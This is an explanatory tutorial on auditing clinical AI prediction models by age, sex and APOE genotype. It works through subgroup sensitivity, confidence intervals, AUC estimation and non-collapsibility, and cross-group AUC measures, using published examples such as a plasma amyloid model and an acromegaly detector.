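# Auditing Clinical AI Models by Age, Sex and Genotype: Estimating Subgroup Performance, Detecting Differences and Handling Multiple Comparisons

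## What a subgroup audit measures

A clinical AI model uses information about a patient, such as blood results, a scan or a hospital record, to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a disease. Developers usually summarize its performance in one or two figures for everyone they tested. A subgroup audit is a planned measurement of the model's performance separately in each of several subgroups, which are sets of patients who share one or more characteristics, such as women, women over 75, or carriers of a particular gene variant. The model is fixed during the audit, meaning that nobody retrains or adjusts it.

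Subgroup breakdowns are still unusual. The scoping review *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found 545 validation studies of radiology products on the market. Only 77 reported both results and patient numbers for at least one subgroup defined by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

### From a score to a decision

The model outputs a score, usually a probability between 0 and 1. To act on the score, a clinic needs a decision threshold, and only patients at or above it get the further test or the treatment. Choosing the threshold is a medical decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary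 advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets the operation she needs. A clinic more concerned about unnecessary surgery would set the threshold higher.

To score the model, an evaluator also needs a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of whether each patient has the condition. This could be a biopsy, a definitive scan, or several years of follow-up. Patients who have the condition according to the reference standard are cases, and the rest are non-cases.

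### One model, one table

GRAD, a blood-test model for Alzheimer's disease, is a convenient worked example. Parankusham, Vanderlip and colleagues (2026) built it in *A Two‐Stage Plasma Biomarker Algorithm Reduces Amyloid PET Use* to predict whether a patient's brain contains deposits of amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the disease. The usual test is an amyloid PET scan, which they price at $3,000. A $350 blood test for another protein, p-tau217, is enough to classify many patients, but about 30% to 50% fall in a "gray zone" where the result is inconclusive.

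GRAD works in two stages. The first formula turns the p-tau217 level into a probability and gives an answer if that probability is below 0.25 or above 0.75. For everyone in between, a second formula adds two more blood markers, the patient's age and whether the patient carries the APOE ε4 gene variant. Patients whose second probability is between 0.40 and 0.60 have the scan.

The development cohort had 145 people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, and amyloid PET was the reference standard. For the overall results, Parankusham and colleagues classified everyone using a threshold of 0.5, including the 16 people who would have gone on to a scan under the full procedure. Each person's score came from a version of the model fitted to the other 144.

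| | Cases (amyloid on PET) | Non-cases (no amyloid on PET) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD positive | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| GRAD negative | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Total | 85 | 60 | 145 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases the model flags at a given threshold, here 76 of 85 (89.4%). Specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag, here 51 of 60 (85.0%). Each is calculated from a single column of the table, which contains only patients with the same true status.

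A doctor who has a patient's result has to read across a row instead. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are cases, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are non-cases. Here they are 76 of 85 and 51 of 60, which match the earlier figures only because GRAD made nine errors of each kind.

Predictive values depend on how common the condition is, so they can differ between groups even when sensitivity and specificity are the same. Suppose GRAD keeps its sensitivity and specificity but is applied to 1,000 people, 20% of whom have amyloid. It would correctly flag about 179 of the 200 cases and wrongly flag 120 of the 800 non-cases, so its positive predictive value would drop to about 60%. This can mislead an audit by age. Alzheimer's disease becomes more common as people get older, so a positive result would be more trustworthy in the older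 group even if sensitivity and specificity were the same at every age.

Two more measures don't depend on a threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counted as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The GRAD cohort has 85 × 60 = 5,100 pairs of a case and a non-case, and the AUC was 0.915, so the case had the higher score in roughly 4,670 of them.

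The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are correct. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the observed frequency of the condition. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 in 100 should have the condition.

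GRAD shows that a model can rank people well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. When Parankusham and colleagues applied the finished model to a second cohort of 1,644 people without cognitive impairment, the AUC held up fairly well at 0.879, but the average predicted risk was 57.5% while 69.6% of participants had amyloid. Sensitivity fell to 76.7% and specificity rose to 88.6%, as expected when predicted risks are too low and the threshold is fixed, though amyloid may also be harder to detect in these healthier people. A model can be miscalibrated in this way for only one subgroup, so Van Calster and colleagues suggest drawing calibration plots for separate subgroups as a check on fairness.

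### How an average hides a weak subgroup

A model's overall sensitivity can hide poor performance in a small subgroup. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 cases, 50 of them in one subgroup, and finds 25 of those 50 and 925 of the other 950. Its overall sensitivity is 95%, but it misses half the cases in the subgroup and under 3% of the rest.

Overall sensitivity is an average of the subgroup sensitivities, weighted by each subgroup's share of the cases. If the model had done as well in the weak subgroup as elsewhere, overall sensitivity would have been 97.4%. The failure is disastrous for the patients affected, but it lowers the overall figure by 2.4 percentage points, which few readers would notice. Because the weights depend on cases rather than patients, young people may fill a clinic and still have little effect on overall sensitivity for a disease of old age, since they contribute hardly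 any cases.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes the audit of a program that detects hip fractures. The program's error rate was 2.5% overall but 50% in hips with abnormal bones or joints. The data had no label for this subgroup until the auditors noticed it among the errors.

### Allowing for chance

The 145 people in the GRAD cohort are a sample, and another 145 would have given somewhat different figures. A confidence interval indicates how much the figures might differ. GRAD's sensitivity was 89.4%, with a 95% interval from 82.7% to 95.6%. Parankusham and colleagues calculated this interval by bootstrapping. They drew 2,000 new sets at random from the existing patients, allowing the same patient to be drawn more than once, and recalculated the sensitivity for each set. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

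If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% therefore describes the procedure, not the chance that the true sensitivity lies within one particular interval, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains. The interval from a single study can be described as the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. An unrepresentative sample violates those assumptions, and readers can't detect this from the interval alone.

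When two groups are compared, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference and every other assumption were correct. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is not the probability that there is no difference, and a large p-value does not show that the two groups are the same.

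GRAD illustrates the last point. In the gray zone of the development cohort, the second formula reached an AUC of 0.781, against 0.739 for p-tau217 alone, but the 49 people there were too few to show whether the extra markers helped (p = 0.54). Among the 630 gray-zone people in the second cohort, the AUCs were 0.793 and 0.719, with a p-value below 0.001.

Even experts misinterpret p-values and confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians, and found misinterpretations in every group. In a subgroup audit, the most damaging mistake is probably to take a p-value above 0.05 as proof that a model works equally well in men and women. Subgroups are small, so audits often miss real differences.

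### Age, sex and genotype

The three characteristics in this kind of audit pose quite different practical problems.

Age is continuous, so splitting patients at 65 separates a 64-year-old from a 65-year-old but groups the 65-year-old with a 90-year-old. The split also loses information. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions*, a guide to pooling clinical trials, cites a case in which dividing body mass index into two groups lost as much information as discarding about a third of the data. The cancer-research guideline *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns that the choice of cut-point can also change the result. An auditor who tries several cut-points and keeps the most striking result is therefore likely to mislead. In *Categorising continuous variables*, Altman (1991) gave the standard remedy of fixing the groups without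 looking at the data. He thought three groups of equal size were a reasonable choice because they can reveal a nonlinear trend.

The alternative is to keep each patient's exact age and estimate performance as a curve across ages. This keeps the information that grouping discards, but it requires an assumption about the curve's shape. The approach is still less common than grouping. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers often treat continuous characteristics as categories for convenience.

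Sex is the easiest of the three to audit because most datasets record it and it usually gives two large groups. The groups can differ in size, however. The GRAD development cohort had 54 women among its 145 participants, and the second cohort was 60% female.

Genotype is harder to audit by than age or sex. The most important example in dementia is APOE, a gene for a protein that carries cholesterol and other fats in the brain. It has three common versions, ε2, ε3 and ε4, and everyone inherits one copy of the gene from each parent. APOE ε4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and two copies raise it more than one. *Now is the time* (Uhlmann, Chan and Goldman, 2026) puts the risk of mild cognitive impairment or dementia by age 85 at 10% to 15% for people without an ε4, 20% to 25% with one copy and 30% to 55% with two. Carrying ε4 is not a diagnosis, since many carriers never develop Alzheimer's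 and about 40% of people with the disease have no ε4.

People carry two copies of the APOE gene, which has three versions, so there are six possible genotypes, some of them very rare. *The proportion of Alzheimer’s disease attributable to apolipoprotein E* (Williams, Heikkinen and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of each genotype in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and among volunteers who had amyloid scans for the A4 prevention trial. *Landscape of Apolipoprotein (APOE) in the Emirati Population* (Mohammed, Al Ameri and colleagues, 2026) reports them for half a million Emiratis.

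| Genotype | UK Biobank, age 60 and over (171,105) | A4 volunteers (4,415) | Emirati Genome Program (506,734) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε2/ε2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| ε2/ε3 | 12.3% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| ε3/ε3 | 58.9% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ε2/ε4 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| ε3/ε4 | 23.4% | 29.2% | 13.2% |
| ε4/ε4 | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The A4 group included 25 people with ε2/ε2, and only one of them had amyloid, so the sensitivity of any amyloid test in that subgroup could only be 0% or 100%. Population studies have the same problem. *The contribution of apolipoprotein E genetic variation to dementia risk*, a study of British South Asians, used ε2/ε2 as its comparison group and estimated that 49.2% of dementia was due to ε3 and ε4, with an interval from −312% to 94.0%. Auditors can avoid the smallest groups by comparing everyone who carries an ε4 with everyone who does not, as Parankusham and colleagues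 did when they broke down GRAD's AUC by age, sex and genotype. However, this puts people with one ε4 copy and people with two in the same group, although their risks differ a good deal.

Patients' genotypes are often unavailable. Uhlmann and colleagues explain that doctors do not routinely test everyone with symptoms for APOE, and that testing is mainly recommended for patients considering anti-amyloid drugs, because ε4 carriers have a higher risk of brain swelling and bleeding on them. If a hospital uses its own records to audit a model by genotype, the audit will therefore mostly cover patients considering those drugs, who may not resemble its other patients. Even in GRAD's research cohort, 13 of the 145 participants had no APOE result.

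### The order of the questions

An audit first estimates the model's performance in each subgroup, with an interval around every estimate, and only then examines whether the gaps between subgroups are real. Liu and colleagues advise treating subgroup findings as hypotheses to confirm in a larger sample, because real gaps are easy to miss in small groups and repeated testing produces false ones.

If a gap remains, the auditor has to find out why. The model may have been trained on too few patients from the subgroup, the disease may be milder and harder to detect in them, or the reference standard may be less reliable for them. The right response depends on the cause, and the options Liu and colleagues list include retraining the model, moving its threshold, adding a human check, excluding the subgroup from its use and withdrawing the model. Retraining is wasted effort if the gap was noise,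 and exclusion can leave the excluded patients with a worse service.

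## Estimating sensitivity, specificity and AUC within a subgroup

Sensitivity and specificity are proportions, so an auditor can estimate them in a subgroup mostly by counting. The auditor fixes the threshold before looking at any subgroup results, fills in a table like GRAD's using only the subgroup's patients, and calculates a confidence interval for each proportion. AUC takes more care because it is based on comparing pairs of patients, and a subgroup's AUC leaves out every pair that includes someone from outside the subgroup.

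### Intervals for a proportion

Suppose a model flags 18 of the 20 cases in a subgroup, a sensitivity of 90%. Introductory textbooks calculate the 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/20). This gives 76.9% to 103.1%, but sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. If the model had flagged all 20 cases, the same formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that 20 cases are enough to show that the model never misses one.

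The trouble is that the formula measures chance variation at the observed sensitivity, which is itself uncertain. Wilson's score interval measures it at each possible true value instead. A true sensitivity p belongs in the interval if

|observed sensitivity − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of cases. If the true sensitivity were 70%, results from 20 cases could easily differ from it by 20 percentage points, so an observed 90% is just within reach. If it were 97%, results would rarely differ by more than about 7 points, and 90% is again just within reach. The interval is therefore lopsided, with more room below the estimate than above it.

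The main alternative is the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the sensitivity at which 18 or more successes in 20 would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the sensitivity at which 18 or fewer would. Exact intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, but they are usually wider than necessary. Wilson intervals contain it close to 95% of the time on average, but slightly less often for some true values. Either is fine for an audit if the auditor chooses it in advance.

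| Cases flagged | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 76.9% to 103.1% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% |
| 180 of 200 | 85.8% to 94.2% | 85.1% to 93.4% | 85.0% to 93.8% |

The choice of method hardly matters with 200 cases. With 20, the data are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 3% to 30%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) is an audit that follows this procedure, with a threshold of 0.5 throughout and a Wilson interval for every sensitivity and specificity.

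### Counting cases and counting patients

The n in these formulas is the number of cases for sensitivity and the number of non-cases for specificity. A large subgroup can therefore still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity if it contains few cases. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested an equation for predicting heart attacks and strokes on 166,088 people, including 9,175 Black people. Only 1.8% of the whole test set had an event. At that rate, the Black subgroup would contain about 160 cases, and an observed sensitivity of 90% would have an interval from about 84% to 94%. An observed specificity of 90%, estimated from about 9,000 non-cases, would have an interval of only about 0.6 percentage points either side.

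The subgroup with fewer cases limits what a comparison between two subgroups can show. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing clinical risk models, therefore treats the number of cases in the smaller group as the effective sample size for comparing sensitivity.

When each patient contributes several images or visits, the results are not independent. Suppose a model flags 180 of 200 images, ten from each of 20 patients with a disease. A confidence interval that treats the images as independent would be far too narrow, because images of the same patient resemble one another. If the model misses one image of a patient, it will probably miss most of the others. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the number of images divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between results from the same patient. With a correlation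 of 0.8, the 200 images carry about as much information as 24 independent ones.

One simple remedy is to combine each patient's images into one score, so that every patient counts once. *Automatic acromegaly detection using deep learning on hand images* (Ohmachi, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) averages the model's output over four randomly chosen images per patient. Another is to keep all the images and bootstrap by patient. Each draw of a patient then includes all of that patient's images, so the resampled sets vary as much as new groups of patients would.

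### One threshold or several

A clinic that uses one threshold for everyone needs to know how the model performs in each subgroup at that threshold. Sensitivity and specificity can differ greatly between subgroups even when the model ranks patients about equally well in each. If scores run lower in one subgroup, its sensitivity will be lower and its specificity higher.

*Explainable Classification Models for Identifying Elevated Gastrointestinal Symptom Burden in Honduran Communities* reports that a model's sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold varied by age. Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, 31.0% had a high symptom burden, and the model had a specificity of 93.3% but a sensitivity of only 31.7%. In the two oldest age bands, where more than 54% had a high burden, sensitivity was high and specificity was low. The model also ranked adolescents less well than other groups, with an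 AUC of 0.650, so the threshold only partly explains the low sensitivity among adolescents.

The hand-photograph study shows how much an audit can depend on this choice. Ohmachi and colleagues built a model to detect acromegaly, a disorder in which excess growth hormone gradually enlarges the hands, feet and facial features. They tested it on 138 patients, 57 of whom had the disease, from three hospitals not used in training. At a shared threshold of 0.417, sensitivity was 89% and specificity 91%. The published sensitivities by sex look similar, at 93% in men and 90% in women.

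However, those two figures can't both come from the shared threshold, because overall sensitivity would then lie between 90% and 93%, not at 89%. Ohmachi and colleagues also report that, at the shared threshold, all six missed cases were women and five of the seven false positives were men. The rounded percentages fit a test set with 27 men and 30 women among the cases, so the results can be reconstructed.

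| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold (reconstructed) | 27 of 27 (100%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Specificity at the shared threshold (reconstructed) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 49 of 51 (96%) |
| Sensitivity in the published breakdown | 93% | 90% |
| Specificity in the published breakdown | 93% | 86% |

The gap in sensitivity between men and women is 20 points at the shared threshold but only 3 in the published breakdown. The most likely explanation is that Ohmachi and colleagues chose a new threshold for each sex, though they do not report doing so. The breakdown by hospital also suggests that they changed thresholds, since it implies 12 false positives where the shared threshold produced 7. The 20-point gap is uncertain because there are so few cases (the Wilson intervals are 88% to 100% for men and 63% to 90% for women), but it is the gap that patients would experience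 if a clinic used the model with one threshold.

Using separate thresholds for each subgroup helps to show whether a weak result comes from poor ranking or from scores that are too low. A clinic could also adopt separate thresholds, but whether it should depends on calibration. If the model is well calibrated in every subgroup, a shared threshold treats people at equal risk equally. Sensitivity will then tend to be lower in lower-risk subgroups, and lowering the threshold for these subgroups to raise it would mean treating some of their members while leaving people at higher risk in other subgroups untreated. If the model underestimates risk in one subgroup, a lower threshold there corrects part of the error, but recalibrating the predictions corrects it more directly.

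Anyone who sets separate thresholds should choose them on different patients from those used to measure performance. Ohmachi and colleagues picked the threshold that maximized the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Their index of 0.81 matches the sensitivity and specificity in the 138-patient test set, so they apparently chose the threshold on those same patients. Doing so overstates performance, most of all in small subgroups. A score that carries no information has a true index of zero, but the best threshold would show an average index of 0.23 with 10 cases and 10 non-cases, and 0.08 with 100 of each. The index also weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which seldom suits a medical decision.

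### Predictive values and how common the condition is

Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, and the exact relationship is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

A model with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, close to GRAD's figures, has a positive predictive value of 60% in an age group where 20% have the condition. In an older group of 1,000 people, 60% of whom have it, the model correctly flags 540 and wrongly flags 60, so its positive predictive value is 90%. The negative predictive value falls from 97% in the younger group to 85% in the older group.

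Two of the hospitals in the acromegaly study differed in just this way.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Most flagged patients at hospital A were healthy, while nearly all those flagged at hospital B had acromegaly. The figures are consistent with 9 cases among 80 patients at A (11% prevalence) and 30 among 40 at B (75%). Ohmachi and colleagues also attribute the difference to prevalence and the mix of patients. Sensitivity and specificity look similar at the two hospitals, but this similarity is uncertain because detecting 8 of 9 cases at A gives a Wilson interval for sensitivity of 57% to 98%.

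Acromegaly is far rarer in the general population, at 8 to 24 people in 100,000, and Ohmachi and colleagues suggest using the model in routine health checkups. Even at 24 in 100,000, a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 91% would produce about 21 true positives and 9,000 false positives per 100,000 people, so only about 1 in 420 people flagged would have the disease. An auditor whose data contain an artificial share of cases should therefore calculate predictive values from the formula, using each subgroup's prevalence in the setting where the clinic will use the model.

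That calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, point out that someone who applies a marker unchanged in a new population is assuming instead that its predictive values stay the same. Either assumption can fail. When a disease is more common in a group, it is often also more advanced and therefore easier to detect. An auditor can check whether sensitivity and specificity differ between subgroups by calculating them in each one instead of relying on the overall figures.

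### Estimating AUC in one subgroup

AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, collected 62 measures of fairness from 41 papers and concluded that the field relies too heavily on measures that need a threshold and pays too little attention to uncertainty. AUC also helps when subgroups differ in prevalence. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* compared measures across six models and found that AUC stayed nearly constant as prevalence changed, except for small fluctuations when cases were extremely rare. Positive and negative predictive values varied far more.

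To estimate a subgroup's AUC, the auditor pairs every case in the subgroup with every non-case in it. With m cases scoring x₁ to xₘ and n non-cases scoring y₁ to yₙ, the Mann-Whitney estimate is

AUC = (1/mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ψ(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where ψ is 1 if the case has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny subgroup has three cases, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four non-cases, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The first case outranks all four non-cases and the second outranks three. The third outranks two and ties with one, which counts as 2.5. The total is 9.5 out of 12 pairs, an AUC of 0.79.

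The 12 pairs are not 12 independent observations, because each patient appears in several of them. The usual way to allow for this is a variance formula that Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988. It gives every patient a personal score. For a case, this is the share of non-cases it outranks, here 1, 0.75 and 0.625. For a non-case, it is the share of cases that outrank it, here 0.33, 0.83, 1 and 1. If S²(cases) and S²(non-cases) are the sample variances of the two sets of personal scores, then

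variance of AUC = S²(cases)/m + S²(non-cases)/n.

In the example, the variance is 0.0365/3 + 0.0995/4 = 0.037, so the standard error is 0.19. The estimate is precise only if both terms are small. A subgroup with 10 cases and 5,000 non-cases has a small second term, but the first term still depends on only 10 people.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.41 to 1.17, which again exceeds the possible maximum. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting back gives 0.28 to 0.97, which is within the possible range but very wide because there are only seven patients. Such adjustments do not help when every case ranks above every non-case, because the DeLong variance is then zero and the interval is the single point 1. This result is quite likely in a subgroup with only a few cases, so it is very weak evidence that the model performs well.

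Bootstrapping, the method behind GRAD's intervals, is the main alternative. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* used 1,000 resamples within each subgroup. The auditors skipped resamples that contained only cases or only non-cases, because these have no AUC. Such resamples are rare in large subgroups, but in a subgroup of 20 patients with three cases, about 4% of resamples would contain no cases and many more would contain only one or two.

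A stratified bootstrap avoids both problems by resampling cases and non-cases separately, so every resample has the original number of each. *CARDINAL Predicts Cardiovascular Risk From Non-contrast Cardiac CT* (2026) used a stratified bootstrap, resampling whole patients, to measure how much a CT-based model improved on other risk predictions. Stratifying doesn't help when every case in a subgroup outranks every non-case (perfect separation), because the same is then true in every resample and the bootstrap interval for the AUC also runs from 1 to 1.

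Repeated measurements complicate both the AUC and its interval. *The Population and Personalized AUCs* distinguishes two versions of the AUC. Roughly, one compares measurements from different patients, and the other compares measurements from the same patient, such as visits before and during a flare-up. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other, so an audit should specify which one it estimates.

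These methods use only the subgroup's own patients. *Model-based metrics* (2021) instead proposes fitting a statistical model to the scores of cases and non-cases across all subgroups, then calculating each subgroup's performance from the fitted distributions. Estimates for small subgroups can be more precise because the model also uses data from larger ones. But their accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about how scores vary, so simple counts are the safer starting point.

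### Why the overall AUC is not an average of subgroup AUCs

Overall sensitivity always lies between the lowest and highest subgroup sensitivities, but overall AUC can fall outside the range of the subgroup AUCs. Most test sets contain many pairs in which the case comes from one subgroup and the non-case from another, and these pairs count toward the overall AUC but not toward any subgroup's. AUC is therefore not collapsible, meaning that its overall value is not a weighted average of its subgroup values.

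As an extreme example, suppose a clinic tests 100 APOE ε4 carriers, 60 of whom have amyloid, and 100 non-carriers, 20 of whom do. The model uses only genotype, scoring every carrier 1 and every non-carrier 0.

| Case | Non-case | Number of pairs | AUC in these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Carrier | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | 0.5 (all ties) |
| Non-carrier | Non-carrier | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 0.5 (all ties) |
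| Carrier | Non-carrier | 60 × 80 = 4,800 | 1 |
| Non-carrier | Carrier | 20 × 40 = 800 | 0 |

Within each genotype, the model doesn't separate people with amyloid from those without it, so both subgroup AUCs are 0.5. The overall AUC is (1,200 + 800 + 4,800 + 0)/9,600, or about 0.71. It exceeds 0.5 only because of the 4,800 pairs that compare a carrier with amyloid to a non-carrier without it. A doctor who already knows a patient's genotype would learn nothing from the score.

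*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the general formula, in which the overall AUC is a weighted average over all four kinds of pair. The weight for each kind is the share of all cases that come from the case's group times the share of all non-cases that come from the non-case's group. In the example, within-group pairs account for only 42% of the weight. With more subgroups that share usually falls further, so the overall AUC depends less on how well the model ranks people within the same subgroup.

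The acromegaly study shows this with real patients. The AUC was 0.90 at both hospital A and hospital B, but 0.96 overall. The third hospital supplied only cases, so it had no AUC. On the reconstructed counts, only about 20% of the 4,617 pairs compared patients from the same hospital. For the overall AUC to reach 0.96, the AUC in the remaining pairs must have been about 0.98. Most of those pairs compare a patient with acromegaly from hospital B or the third hospital with a healthy patient from A. The cases at A may have been harder to recognize, or the hospitals' photographs may have differed in some way the model picked up. Either way, 0.90 is the better guide to how the model would perform in a single hospital, though at A it rests on only nine cases.

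Selecting patients by any characteristic that predicts the disease, such as age, can lower the AUC. A model that uses age can easily rank an 85-year-old with dementia above a healthy 50-year-old, and such pairs raise its AUC in the whole population. A band of patients aged 80 to 85 contains no such pairs. Every age band can therefore have a lower AUC than the whole population, even if the model isn't faulty in any of them. *Analyses within risk strata overestimate gain in discrimination* found that, in research on calcium deposits in the coronary arteries, discrimination was worse within every risk group than in the whole population. Conversely, broadening the population can raise the AUC. In *change in patient population can affect auc*, a simulated teaching example, a blood-sugar measure predicted foot ulcers with an AUC of 0.77 among people with diabetes, and adding 1,000 people with neither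 diabetes nor ulcers raised it to 0.93.

In the worst case, a model that discriminates well across the whole population does no better than chance within each group. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) constructs a map example in which a point's east-west position has an AUC of 0.73 across the whole area but 0.47 and 0.50 in its two halves. Similarly, adding previous diagnosis to the model in the Honduran study improved its overall performance, but almost all the gain came from separating people with a previous diagnosis from people without one.

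An auditor should therefore compare subgroup AUCs with each other rather than with the overall AUC. Even then, the comparison is fair only if risk varies about as much within each subgroup. Patients aged 65 and over span a wider range of risk than patients aged 65 to 69, and the AUC will tend to be higher among them for that reason alone.

### Comparing patients across subgroups

Pairs of patients from different subgroups complicate the overall AUC, but they also contain information that subgroup AUCs lack. A subgroup's AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients within that subgroup, so it stays the same if every score in the subgroup is too low by the same amount. Such a shift can do great harm when the subgroups share a threshold.

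Suppose that men's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for non-cases and on 1.5 for cases. Women have the disease equally often, but every score is one unit lower. The AUC is 0.86 in both sexes, so an audit based on AUC alone would find no difference. At a threshold of 0.75, halfway between the two averages for men, the model detects 77% of the men with the disease but only 40% of the women. The acromegaly study showed a similar pattern at the shared threshold. The AUCs were 0.97 in men and 0.94 in women, but sensitivity was much lower and specificity higher in women.

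Cross-group AUC (xAUC), which Kallus and Zhou described in 2019, detects such shifts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case from another, so each pair of groups has two xAUCs. In the example, a man with the disease scores higher than a healthy woman 96% of the time, while a woman with the disease scores higher than a healthy man only 64% of the time. This difference shows that women's scores are shifted down relative to men's, which disadvantages women with the disease.

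Three groups give nine AUCs, including the three within-group AUCs, and six APOE genotypes would give 36. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a single figure for each group, the group-level AUC (gAUC), which uses every pair of a case and a non-case in which at least one belongs to the group.

They tried it on PREVENT, the equation behind the 166,088-person test set. PREVENT estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol.

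| Group | Within-group AUC | Group-level AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 |

PREVENT's within-group AUC is about the same in every group, but its group-level AUC differs substantially between Asian patients and both Black and White patients, and between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients. Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual subgroup analysis can hide differences that matter when the same decision rule applies to everyone.

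The principle is sound, but these results need caution because the differences between groups reverse when Wang and colleagues take account of when each event occurred. In that version, Asian patients have the highest value of the three racial groups, at 0.840 against 0.765 for Black and 0.767 for White patients, and Hispanic patients score 0.841 against 0.775. For patients with public insurance, the value is 0.630 with timing included and 0.825 without it. The within-group values barely differ between the two versions. Wang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Until it is explained, the study is better evidence that cross-group comparisons can change conclusions about a model than that PREVENT ranks any particular group badly.

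Group-level AUC can also hide differences when an audit compares only two groups, such as men and women or carriers and non-carriers. Every cross-group pair then involves both groups, so both groups' AUCs include the same cross-group pairs. In the example with shifted scores, and with equal numbers of men and women, the group-level AUC is 0.82 for both sexes, so an auditor can't tell from it that the sexes differ or that women are worse off. For two groups, the auditor should report the two cross-group AUCs instead. Wang and colleagues warn that all these figures are uncertain in small groups, even when the whole dataset is large, and suggest using DeLong's method or bootstrapping to calculate confidence intervals.

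A good group-level AUC also doesn't show that a model is useful within a group. The genotype-only score would have a group-level AUC of 0.75 for carriers and 0.78 for non-carriers, even though it can't distinguish between two people with the same genotype.

Unequal cross-group AUCs do not prove that a model is faulty either. If carriers have a higher risk than non-carriers, a correct model will give them higher scores, and carriers with the disease will outrank healthy non-carriers more often than non-carriers with the disease outrank healthy carriers. In the example with men and women, the shift was an error only because the disease was equally common in both and there was no reason for the scores to differ. Calibration can distinguish the two situations, because a group's lower scores are justified if its predicted risks are well calibrated.

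## What small subgroups do to the results

Trigeminal neuralgia causes sudden, severe facial pain, often because a blood vessel presses on a nerve. Surgeons can move the vessel away, but the operation doesn't always work. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective study*, built a model that uses MRI scans to predict which patients will get lasting relief. In 100 patients from one hospital, the model's AUC was 0.847 overall, 0.839 in the 31 men and 0.851 in the 69 women. These similar AUCs look like good evidence that the model works equally well in both sexes.

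The published success rates are 90.3% for men and 94.2% for women, so the operation failed in only 3 men and 4 women. The AUC for men is therefore calculated from 84 pairs, each matching one of the 3 failed operations with one of the 28 successful ones. Each failure appears in a third of the pairs, so a different score for one of these three men could have changed the AUC by as much as 0.33. The count of three is also uncertain, because the paper's baseline table lists six failures (two men and four women) and one patient lost to follow-up.

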